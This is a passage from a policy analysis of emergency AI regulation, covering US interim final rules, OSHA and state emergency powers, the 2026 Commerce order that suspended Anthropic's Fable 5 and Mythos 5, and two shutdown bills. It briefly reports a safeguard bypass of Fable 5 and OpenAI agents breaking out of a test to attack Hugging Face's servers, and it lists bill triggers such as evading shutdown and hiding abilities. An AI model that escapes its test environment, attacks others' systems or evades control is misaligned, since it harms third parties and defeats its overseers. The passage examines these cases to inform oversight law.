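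The decision protects only the final rule, though, so the interim rule can still be challenged. In *Sorenson* the FCC had already replaced its interim rules, but the company could still challenge them because it had lost payments while they applied. An AI company that paid a fine under an interim rule issued without good cause could presumably do the same. Until a final rule exists, a court that finds no good cause will usually cancel the interim rule.

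### Emergency standards for workplaces

Some agencies have their own emergency powers. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, can issue an emergency temporary standard that binds employers as soon as it is published. To do so, OSHA has to show that workers face grave danger from a toxic substance or a new hazard, and that the standard is necessary to protect them. The emergency standard also serves as the proposal for a permanent one, which OSHA is supposed to finish within six months.

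OSHA's emergency standards have fared poorly in court. A federal appeals court noted in 2021 that OSHA had issued ten in fifty years, and that only one of the six challenged had survived. The 1983 asbestos standard is typical of those that failed. It cut the permitted level of airborne fibres to a quarter of the old limit, which OSHA estimated would save at least 80 lives. The judges accepted that 80 deaths would be a grave danger, but struck the standard down because they found the estimate too uncertain and thought OSHA could get much of the benefit by enforcing its existing rule. According to the Congressional Research Service, OSHA did not issue another emergency standard until the pandemic.

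The six-month term has been a problem even without a lawsuit. OSHA issued an emergency standard on COVID-19 for health care workplaces in June 2021 and withdrew most of it that December because the agency had not finished a permanent one.

OSHA's other pandemic standard, issued on 5 November 2021, required employers with at least 100 workers to mandate either vaccination or masks and weekly tests. It covered about 84 million people, according to a count reported by NAAG. The Supreme Court blocked it on 13 January 2022, in *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA*, and OSHA withdrew it within two weeks.

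The majority objected that Congress had given OSHA power over workplace dangers, while people could catch COVID-19 at home, at school or at a football match. It did not dispute that the pandemic was urgent. Three justices dissented, arguing that protecting workers from a new hazard was the core of OSHA's job. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Stays OSHA Vaccination and Testing Standard* (2022) describes the standard's broad reach across large employers. The majority would have allowed narrower rules, according to Safety+Health's *Supreme Court halts OSHA’s ETS on COVID-19*, such as those for researchers who handle the virus or for especially crowded workplaces.

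The Supreme Court decided *NFIB v. OSHA* on the same day as *Biden v. Missouri*. Both cases concerned vaccination rules published on 5 November 2021, and both agencies cited the coming winter as a reason for urgency. OSHA lost, while the health secretary won mainly because Congress had authorized the secretary to set health and safety conditions for hospitals that take federal money. An agency that wants to regulate AI in a hurry should therefore first check what its statute authorizes. OSHA might be able to act quickly on a warehouse robot that injures workers, but it has no evident power over a model that helps somebody attack a hospital's computers.

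### Emergency rules in California and New York

State procedures set tighter time limits. In California, an agency has to show that it must act immediately to avoid serious harm to public health, safety or welfare. It normally gives five working days' notice to people who have requested it, then sends the regulation to the state's Office of Administrative Law. The public has five days to comment to that office, which has ten days to approve or reject the regulation. An approved regulation lasts 180 days. The agency can readopt it twice, for 90 days each time, if it has made real progress towards a permanent one.

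Under California law, if an agency knew about the situation early enough to use the ordinary procedure, its finding of emergency must explain why it did not. Convenience and speculation do not count as reasons.

To adopt an emergency rule, a New York agency must find that public health, safety or welfare requires it to adopt the rule immediately, and that the ordinary procedure would be contrary to the public interest. The rule takes effect when the agency files it and lasts up to 90 days. The agency can then readopt it for up to 60 days at a time, with no fixed limit on the number of readoptions.

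| Instrument | What the agency must show | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Federal interim final rule | Good cause | No limit unless the agency or Congress sets one |
| OSHA emergency standard | Grave danger to workers, and necessity | Six months |
| California emergency regulation | Immediate action needed to avoid serious harm | 180 days, plus two readoptions of 90 days |
| New York emergency rule | Immediate adoption needed for health, safety or welfare | 90 days, then 60 days per readoption |

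All of these time limits are too short for a standard that takes 28.5 months, the length of CEN's timetable. A California emergency regulation would expire in less than a year, and a New York agency would have to readopt its rule 13 times. The limits make sense for a flood or an outbreak. When a standard is late, an agency in either state should use an emergency rule only until it can adopt an ordinary one.

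### How often interim rules become final

*Federal Rulemaking* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counts the major rules that federal agencies published without first proposing them. Between 20 January 2013 and 20 January 2025, agencies published more than 27,000 rules, of which 1,177 were major. Those major rules included 116 interim final rules and 12 direct final rules.

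| Major interim final rules | Number |
|---|---|
| Issued without a proposal | 116 |
| Cited good cause | 82 |
| Asked for comments | 115 |
| Received comments | 109 |
| Followed by a final rule | 52 |
| Final rule documented how the agency considered the comments | 49 |
| Never followed by a final rule | 64 |

In the 82 rules citing good cause, agencies said that prior comment would be contrary to the public interest in 75, impracticable in 53 and unnecessary in 13. Many rules gave more than one ground. The D.C. Circuit had said in *Mack Trucks* that notice would harm the public only in rare cases, so agencies evidently use "contrary to the public interest" more loosely than judges do. Of all 116 rules, 53 relied on another statute that let the agency skip notice and comment, sometimes in addition to good cause, and 17 cited one of the APA's exceptions for particular subjects, such as grants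 and foreign affairs. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025, an interim final rule on exports of advanced chips, relied on an exemption in export-control law.

Agencies issued more interim final rules during the pandemic. Counting direct final rules, they issued 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021, but between two and ten in other years. In their haste, agencies described the expected costs and benefits of only 18 of the 55 pandemic rules, compared with 93% of the interim rules issued before or after the emergency.

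Some of the 64 interim rules with no final rule are probably permanent, but that count may overstate how often interim rules become permanent. Of the 116 rules, 30 set the terms of a pandemic loan programme for small businesses, and many of those may have served their purpose. Even if all 30 are among the 64, agencies left 34 of the other 86, or about 40%, without a final rule. The Congressional Research Service cites an earlier count by the American Action Forum, a think tank, that found no final rule for 69% of interim rules under President Obama and 82% in President Trump's first term.

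GAO did not judge whether any claim of good cause was sound. A final rule that discusses the comments may not have changed because of them. The study does not separate expired rules from those that still apply, and it covers only major rules, so it would miss a cheap reporting duty for a dozen AI companies. It also stops before April 2025, when a presidential memorandum told agencies to use good cause to repeal regulations they considered unlawful, so the figures for later years may be quite different.

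### A worked case: reporting AI incidents

Suppose Congress has passed a law that requires frontier developers to report serious incidents to a new federal AI office. The law leaves the details, such as what counts as serious and how soon a report is due, to a consensus standard, and lets the office make rules to carry out the reporting requirement. The standard was due in month 12, but in month 6 the committee writing it announced that it would need until month 30. By month 20 the office has received hardly any reports and drafts an interim final rule.

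#### Authority

The office has a stronger legal basis than OSHA had, because Congress has given it power over this subject. An agency without such a law would have to interpret an older one broadly. In September 2024, for example, the Commerce Department proposed requiring AI developers to report quarterly under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industry and national defence. It used the ordinary rulemaking procedure and never finished the rule. A court might accept that law as a basis for asking developers about military uses of AI, but not for imposing a general duty to report accidents.

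Good cause does not exempt the office from the Paperwork Reduction Act. Federal agencies need approval from the White House budget office before they collect the same information from ten or more people or companies, and a rule that applies to a whole industry counts as reaching ten even if the industry has fewer than ten companies. Emergency approval lasts at most 180 days, so the office would have to apply for ordinary approval almost at once.

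#### Ground and facts

Developers would care a lot about this rule, so comments are not "unnecessary". Advance warning would not help them evade it either. The office therefore has to rely on "impracticable" and explain what would go wrong during the months that an ordinary rule takes.

The office should lose a challenge to its interim rule if its only defense is that the standard is late. The delay became public in month 6. If the office had proposed a rule then and taken a full year to complete it, it would have finished in month 18, two months before it started drafting the interim rule. Developers' uncertainty does not help its case either, because courts do not count a wish for legal clarity as good cause. The office could reply that it reasonably trusted the committee's first timetable, but that might excuse only the first six months, not the next fourteen. Standards committees are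 often late and their timetables are easy to look up, so a regulator should plan for delay from the beginning.

Now suppose that in month 18 a developer's AI agents break out of a test and attack another company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. The office learns of it from a news report five weeks later, then finds that two other developers had seen similar behaviour in their own agents and told nobody. If the office publishes its rule in month 20, its case is much stronger, because it has a specific event, evidence that the lack of reporting made things worse, and a delay of only two months, the same as the health secretary's. If frontier releases are still about 49 days apart, one laboratory would release five or six new models with no duty to report during a nine-month rulemaking.

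The office would still need to show how the reports would help prevent harm, since collecting them does not prevent harm by itself. It might commit to warning other developers within three days of a serious report. It should also answer the question that the FCC ignored and explain why alternatives, such as asking the handful of developers to report voluntarily, would not be enough. Opponents would argue that the office should have foreseen this kind of attack and acted in month 6. That objection is serious, and a court could rule either way. I think the odds would favour the office only if it limited the rule to the danger it had documented and left out matters like biased hiring software.

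#### Publication, comments and the final rule

The interim rule would be short and require reports only for the kinds of incident in the office's finding. It could take effect two weeks after publication, to give each developer time to name a contact. The office would have to explain a longer lead time, because a delay makes the rule look less urgent. Agencies can have good reasons for a delay, though. In July 2021, for example, several departments issued an interim rule on surprise medical bills that applied only from the following January, and explained that insurers and hospitals needed the time to prepare.

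The office would take comments for 60 days and hold a few open sessions with developers, security researchers and the companies that might be victims. It should also ask for comments on the good-cause finding, at least to learn the objections before a judge hears them. The interim rule would expire 12 months after publication, so the office would have about ten months to read the comments and issue a final rule before then. That is realistic, since the FCC and the EPA both went from interim to final rules in less than eight months. If a court cancelled the interim rule before the final one was ready, the office could continue work on the final rule, since the comments would still count.

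If an office cannot show a recent danger, a slower but much safer option is to propose an ordinary rule, publish a voluntary reporting form the same day, and aim to finish the rule within nine months.

#### Settling the question in the statute

Congress could avoid most of this argument by waiving notice and comment in the statute, since it knows in advance that the standard may be late. It did this during the pandemic, when it told the Small Business Administration to issue its loan rules without regard to the usual notice requirements. An AI statute could let the office issue one interim rule on incident reporting this way if no standard exists by a fixed date. The waiver should be explicit, because courts have sometimes struggled to tell whether Congress meant to displace notice and comment.

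The drawback is that no judge would then check whether the rule was urgent. The Regulatory Accountability Act, a bill introduced in the 118th Congress, suggests a reasonable limit. An interim rule would expire after 180 days unless the agency had begun the ordinary procedure. With a similar clause, an AI office could act when a standard was late without having to declare an emergency, but it could not keep the interim rule in place indefinitely without beginning the ordinary procedure.

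## Emergency orders against a single model or company

An interim rule covers a whole industry and takes weeks or months to prepare. A government worried about one model can instead send an order to one company, and that order can take effect the same day. The US Commerce Department did this in June 2026, when an export-control letter led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models within hours. Members of Congress have since introduced two bills that would authorize such orders by statute.

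### The order of 12 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and offered it only to selected partners for defensive use. The White House began drafting an executive order on reviewing such models before release. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) reports that in an early draft the White House asked developers for access up to 90 days before release. The White House pulled the order on 21 May, after President Trump reportedly worried that it would hold American companies back against Chinese ones.

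Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June with the period cut to 30 days. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the official text, gave several agencies 60 days to set up the review. The head of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government early access, and help choose the trusted partners who will get the model next. Under section 3(c), the order does not create a mandatory licence. The order does not specify what happens to a developer that declines to take part.

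On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of security partners. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute both helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around part of them, and the government heard about it.

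Commerce's letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was still evaluating them.

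On 26 June Commerce let a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, and exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls on that model. It lifted all the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which the company says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days before it was withdrawn, and it returned on 1 July, nearly three weeks later.

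### Two accounts of one bypass

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. He said that a trusted partner had shown that users could get around Fable's safeguards and reach dangerous abilities, that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the letter was a last resort. An unnamed official gave Axios a slightly different reason, quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own computer systems, perhaps within weeks.

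Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency. He told a House committee in July that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It called the bypass narrow and the flaws it revealed minor and already known. It also said that if the government withdrew every company's models over bypasses of this kind, nearly all new releases would stop. Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that the company had tested the most serious part of the Amazon finding on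 eight other models, including some of its own weaker ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and that all eight produced the same result.

The disagreement is about *r*, the share of the risk that a measure removes. If weaker models can do the same thing, an attacker can switch to one of them, and withdrawing Fable removed almost no risk. If the bypass unlocked abilities that only Fable had, withdrawing it removed a good deal of risk. Anthropic has an obvious interest in its answer, but it named the models it tested, while Commerce published no test results. Still, reproducing one demonstration on other models does not show how much further a skilled attacker could have taken the technique with Fable.

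The official's wish for time could be a good reason for the controls even if Anthropic was right about the technique. The executive order gave agencies until 2 July to take steps to strengthen federal systems, and Commerce lifted the controls two days before that deadline. It is hard to know whether the new filter or the passage of time did more to end the controls.

Outside critics mostly criticized how the government acted. Transformer called the result the worst version of a licensing system, because Commerce acted after release and without agreed thresholds. The free-market R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argued that all software has flaws that need patching, and that not every flaw is a national security crisis. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, thought the order had hurt the people who defend computer systems.

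Some critics suspected that a grudge lay behind the June order. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the two were in court over it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the order. *The Anthropic episode*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, offers a more charitable reading, in which officials had a safety concern and used the only tool immediately available. This fits the official's remarks to Axios, since a model that needs locking down is dangerous in American hands too. It doesn't rule out a grudge, and because the letter stated no reasons, nobody could tell from it whether a grudge played a part.

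### Is using a model an export?

Commerce relied on two powers, and both depend on something being exported.

The first is the "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that certain exports now need a licence. It has often used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. BIS doesn't have to take comments or show good cause, as it would for an interim final rule, and Kessler testified that the letter needed no review by other departments. Commerce cited a regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of listed countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter applied equally to a Canadian programmer. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the risk from foreign intelligence services had some factual basis but finds no precedent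 for a worldwide requirement on that ground.

The second power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), Commerce can set "interim controls" on emerging technology that is essential to national security. This is a fallback power, since Congress evidently expected some technologies to arrive before the rules for them. But it covers exporting or re-exporting a technology, or transferring it within a foreign country, and a person who uses Fable 5 from Toronto receives text from Anthropic's servers, not the model itself.

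American export law also treats the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a release has traditionally meant revealing the technology itself, such as its source code, and that BIS said in 2016 that potential access alone doesn't count. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which Mayer Brown notes are still on the bureau's website, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access and would be unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

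The government has two reasonable replies. First, export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so Rozenshtein thinks they arguably cover a model's answers when those answers would help build or run hacking tools. This would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking all use only if Anthropic's filters could not separate them from the rest, which is in dispute. Second, Commerce could argue that access to a model gives the technology away, because a rival can train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds that programmers can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from finished software, and the rules do not treat handing over finished software as a release.

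Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, fit the export rules much better. But a control on weights would have restricted Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom were presumably needed to fix the safeguards, and would not have affected ordinary users.

#### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. Its tools depend on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. The company asked the court to cancel the directive and said it would seek an order suspending the directive in the meantime. Anthropic did not join the case.

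The government normally has 60 days to answer a complaint, and Commerce lifted the controls after seven, leaving no directive to cancel. Courts usually dismiss a case at that point, with a narrow exception for short-lived government actions likely to affect the same plaintiff again. The suit does not seem to have produced a ruling on whether remote use is an export, so Commerce could send another letter on the same theory. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also do better by cooperating than by suing. That is probably good advice for each company, but if they all follow it, no judge will settle the export question.

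### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview. It said the government had asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The 12-day delay is about a quarter of the recent 49-day gap between one laboratory's frontier models.

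Commerce did not need to send OpenAI a letter. When a congressman asked in July what would make the next laboratory come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this amounts to licensing. It also reports that the administration finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but objects that a president could use an unpublished process to favour some companies over others.

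The letter may not legally conflict with the executive order's promise of no licensing, though the think tank also sees a stark contradiction between the two. Section 3(c) only stops officials from reading that section of the order as a source of licensing power, and Commerce used a different law.

### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act has a procedure for this kind of emergency. Under section 8 the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve one of three things:

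- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- a cyberattack or serious crime by the model itself, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The Secretary can begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination and lapses after 45 days. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent. A final order requires a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. It lapses after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.

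Both kinds of order take effect on delivery. Each has to state its basis, what the developer must stop doing and by when, and the conditions for lifting it. If a fix would remove the risk, the order must describe the fix. Once the developer meets the conditions, or the danger passes, the Secretary has to lift the order. An order applies to the model itself, so a developer could not escape it by retraining the same weights and renaming the result.

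According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the developer can ask for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order. The developer can then go to the federal district court in Washington, and from there to the D.C. Circuit. Congress receives every order and a report twice a year. The penalty for breaking an order is up to $10 million per violation per day. Wilful violations are crimes, with prison terms of up to ten years according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk.

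The drafting has some weak points. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment only if the department has already published methods for making one, so a Secretary who publishes no methods doesn't have to prepare one. The bill sets no limit on the number of renewals. To prevent a repeat of June, section 8 would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But the June letter cited a risk of diversion to foreign intelligence services, and a future Secretary could argue that this is a different ground. Congress could close this gap by applying section 8 to any federal order that has the effect of taking a frontier model off the market.

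### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a rival bill on 23 July, the same day as the FRONTIER Act and two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The U.S. House of Representatives' official record lists it as H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) sets out most of the bill's terms, and Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* adds detail on what it covers.

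| | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting Commerce and the director of national intelligence |
| Developers covered | Any that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those earning at least $500 million a year from a model that cost over $100 million in computing to train |
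| Harm | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Triggers include 10 deaths, $100 million in damage, evading shutdown, hiding abilities and loss of control |
| Duty before any emergency | None in section 8 | Keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down the model |
| Top daily penalty for defying an order | $10 million | $20 million |

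The Kill Switch Act deals mainly with models that misbehave, and the attack on Hugging Face would probably count as loss of control. Meeting section 8 would be harder, because the Secretary would have to show that more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage was in prospect. In the June case, by contrast, Fable 5 did what users asked, and the worry was about who might use it. None of the triggers in the table clearly fits that case unless somebody had already done serious damage with the model.

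The bill's best feature is the standing duty to be able to shut a model down, since a shutdown order is little use if the developer has never worked out how to carry it out. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports a penalty of up to $2 million a day for lacking this ability. However, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would first have to write rules on which companies, models and incidents are covered, and late rules could delay the duty. It is also unclear how a company could comply after publishing its weights, because it can't switch off copies on other people's computers. Congress could sensibly take the standing duty from this bill and the procedure from the other.

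### The June case under section 8

By Sacks's account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the model or pull it. If section 8 had been law when the government learned of the bypass, between 9 and 12 June, that request would have had to be a formal notice, unless Commerce thought the danger too urgent for one. The notice would have left a record of what officials asked for and how Anthropic answered.

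On 12 June, Commerce would have had to state, at least provisionally, that Fable 5 threatened a disaster of the size specified in the bill. Sacks's description of the bypass might support that. Anthropic would have pointed to the eight other models, but the bill is unclear on whether that is a defence. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in a source "other than a foundation model", which suggests that a rival chatbot doesn't count as such a source. But help with a weapon qualifies only if it is "not publicly available", and anybody could use GPT-5.5. A judge would have to choose between these readings unless the sponsors first clarified whether help from a competing model counts as publicly available.

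Section 8 allows an order to cover particular uses, users or channels, or to apply only while a named safeguard is missing. Commerce could have suspended security-related work on the public version of Fable 5 until Anthropic had a better filter, and left Mythos 5 available to its partners. Britain's testers and Anthropic's foreign engineers could have kept working, because the order would not have depended on nationality. It would have included a timetable for compliance, though nothing in section 8 would have prevented Commerce from allowing only 90 minutes.

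At the hearing, Commerce would have had to prove its case. If Anthropic's comparison had held up, officials would have had to lift the order or explain why similar models could stay on sale. Legion might have been worse off because, according to the sponsors' summary, only the developer would get a hearing.

Commerce lifted the actual controls on day 18. A provisional order dated 12 June would have run until 27 July, so the Secretary would never have reached the stage that requires a written finding. In an emergency this short, a duty to state at the start what the developer has to fix is the more useful protection. Requiring the written finding within, say, ten days of a provisional order would add little work, since officials who have just shut down a widely used product should know why they did it.

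Congress would have received the order immediately. Instead, the letter became public when Bloomberg published it on 16 June, and in July House members were still asking Kessler about its basis.

The GPT-5.6 case might have gone much the same way under section 8, because the section limits orders and the government only made a request. But the threat behind the request would have been weaker if Commerce had needed to show an imminent catastrophe to carry it out.

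### Stopping one model, guiding the others

An order works fast when a company runs the model on servers it controls. Anthropic turned off two models in an evening, which no interim rule could have achieved. This gives the government time to test a suspected weakness, warn possible victims or strengthen its own systems. Under section 8, a provisional and a final order together last 135 days, and a single laboratory might release two more frontier models in that time. An order also does not affect copies that people have already downloaded, or a competitor's model with the same ability.

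The main weakness of an emergency order as a substitute for a standard is that other developers learn very little from it. After June they knew that a bypass could get a product suspended, but not how serious the bypass had to be or which safeguards would satisfy Commerce. Early access was evidently not enough, because the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and suspended it anyway. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* makes this point about one-off private directives in general, and suggests that Commerce publish the nature of the threat and the steps that would remove it. Without that information, the safest course for a developer is to ask permission, as OpenAI in effect did.

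Aviation regulators can issue an emergency order quickly and also tell companies how to comply. In January 2024, after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded about 171 Boeing 737 MAX 9 aircraft within a day. It published the order, and less than three weeks later it approved a detailed inspection that each aircraft had to pass before returning to service, so every airline with that model knew what to do. The agency could specify the inspection because engineers agree on how a panel should be bolted to a fuselage. There is no such agreement yet on how hard it should be to get around an AI model's safeguards.

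Two proposals address this gap. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control on any model that has them, using a category the bureau keeps for newly controlled items. All developers would face the same threshold. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score each bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the June bypass would score low on added ability.

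A shared scale would at least let officials and companies argue about the same thing, but they would still have to decide what score justifies an order. The companies drafting the scale also sell the models that would be scored on it. Amazon's position is especially odd because it invests in Anthropic, found the bypass and is now helping to write the scale.

The June case may also discourage researchers from reporting flaws, because a partner's product was off the market worldwide within days of a report by Amazon's researchers. It might also tempt companies to report rivals. Officials could reduce both risks by having their own testers check a report before acting, if the danger allows time. When they lift an order, they could also publish the general nature of the weakness and the safeguards they accepted. In June, the most detailed public account of the fix came from Anthropic rather than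 from officials.

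## What a provisional AI rule can require when no standard exists

After choosing a legal instrument, a government still has to decide what the rule will require of companies, which a consensus standard would have specified. Without a standard, officials can choose among about six kinds of requirement, which differ mainly in how much knowledge it takes to write them. An official who knows little about AI can order a developer to document how it handles risk. To set a pass mark for a test, the official would need to know which ability is dangerous, how to measure it and what score is too high.

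### Frameworks that companies write themselves

Three American states have chosen the requirement that is easiest to draft, which is that developers publish and follow their own safety frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earned over $500 million in the previous year. The text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an online library of AI laws. These developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework describing their approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, safeguards, the use of outside testers and the security of unreleased models. They must review the framework every year and publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model.

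Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed wide obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that narrowed it and brought it close to California's law. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which copies most of California's text and adds a yearly audit.

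| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework due | From the start | From the start | 1 January 2028 |
| Ordinary incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Report of imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 1 January 2028 |
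| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

A legislature can write such a law knowing only which subjects matter, but enforcing it is harder. In all three states the attorney general can sue a large developer that publishes nothing, misleads the public about its framework or fails to follow it. To prove that a developer didn't follow its framework, the state has to find out what happened inside the company, which is why California and Illinois also protect employees who report problems. New York's oversight office and enforcement unit will both be new when the state's law takes effect. The office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), and the attorney general announced the separate enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes,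 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

One of the ten subjects is how the developer incorporates national and international standards. Because no standard yet measures how dangerous a frontier model is, a developer can cover this subject just by citing ISO/IEC 42001.

A developer can also rewrite its promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). It cited collective action problems, meaning that one company's pause achieves little if its rivals carry on. All three state laws allow such changes if the developer publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. A developer whose new model crossed a threshold in early March could therefore raise the threshold, release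 the model a week later and publish the new framework and justification at the end of the month. A court might not accept this, but the statutes do not clearly forbid it. The $1 million penalty is also small, at about 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company covered.

### What the company frameworks contain

A law that makes companies follow their own safety frameworks is only as strict as those frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) is the most detailed assessment of them. It scores the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, it gives the score, the passages that support it, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

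The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice found in the group on every criterion.

| Part of risk management | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
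| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody had yet listed. None reached 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and companies often set thresholds using words like "severe" without explaining how to measure severity. Seven of the twelve had no commitment to internal audit. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, which makes it hard for an attorney general to show that a company broke its commitment.

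Stelling and colleagues graded documents, so a company with good habits but a thin framework would score badly. They mostly checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it would work, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. Most of them work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter risk management, and one of them, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the scheme their criteria are based on. A different grader might well have put the median at 30%, but would be unlikely to find a clear limit on acceptable risk in a text that has none.

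The peer ceiling is the most useful number for a drafter. A provisional rule could require every practice that at least one large developer has already adopted, and nobody could easily call those practices impossible. That would roughly triple the median score without any new science. The gain would be largest in governance, where companies can borrow practices from banks and airlines, and smallest in risk analysis, where even the best practices add up to only 39%. But a company that expects its voluntary promises to become compulsory may make fewer of them, unless it wants its competitors to be bound too.

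### The European code's safety chapter

The most detailed stopgap text for frontier AI is the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, which developers can use to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists. The chapter also relies on company frameworks, but specifies much more of what goes in them. Its ten commitments amount to a sequence of steps.

1. The developer identifies the serious risks its model might pose. Four are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, sophisticated cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.
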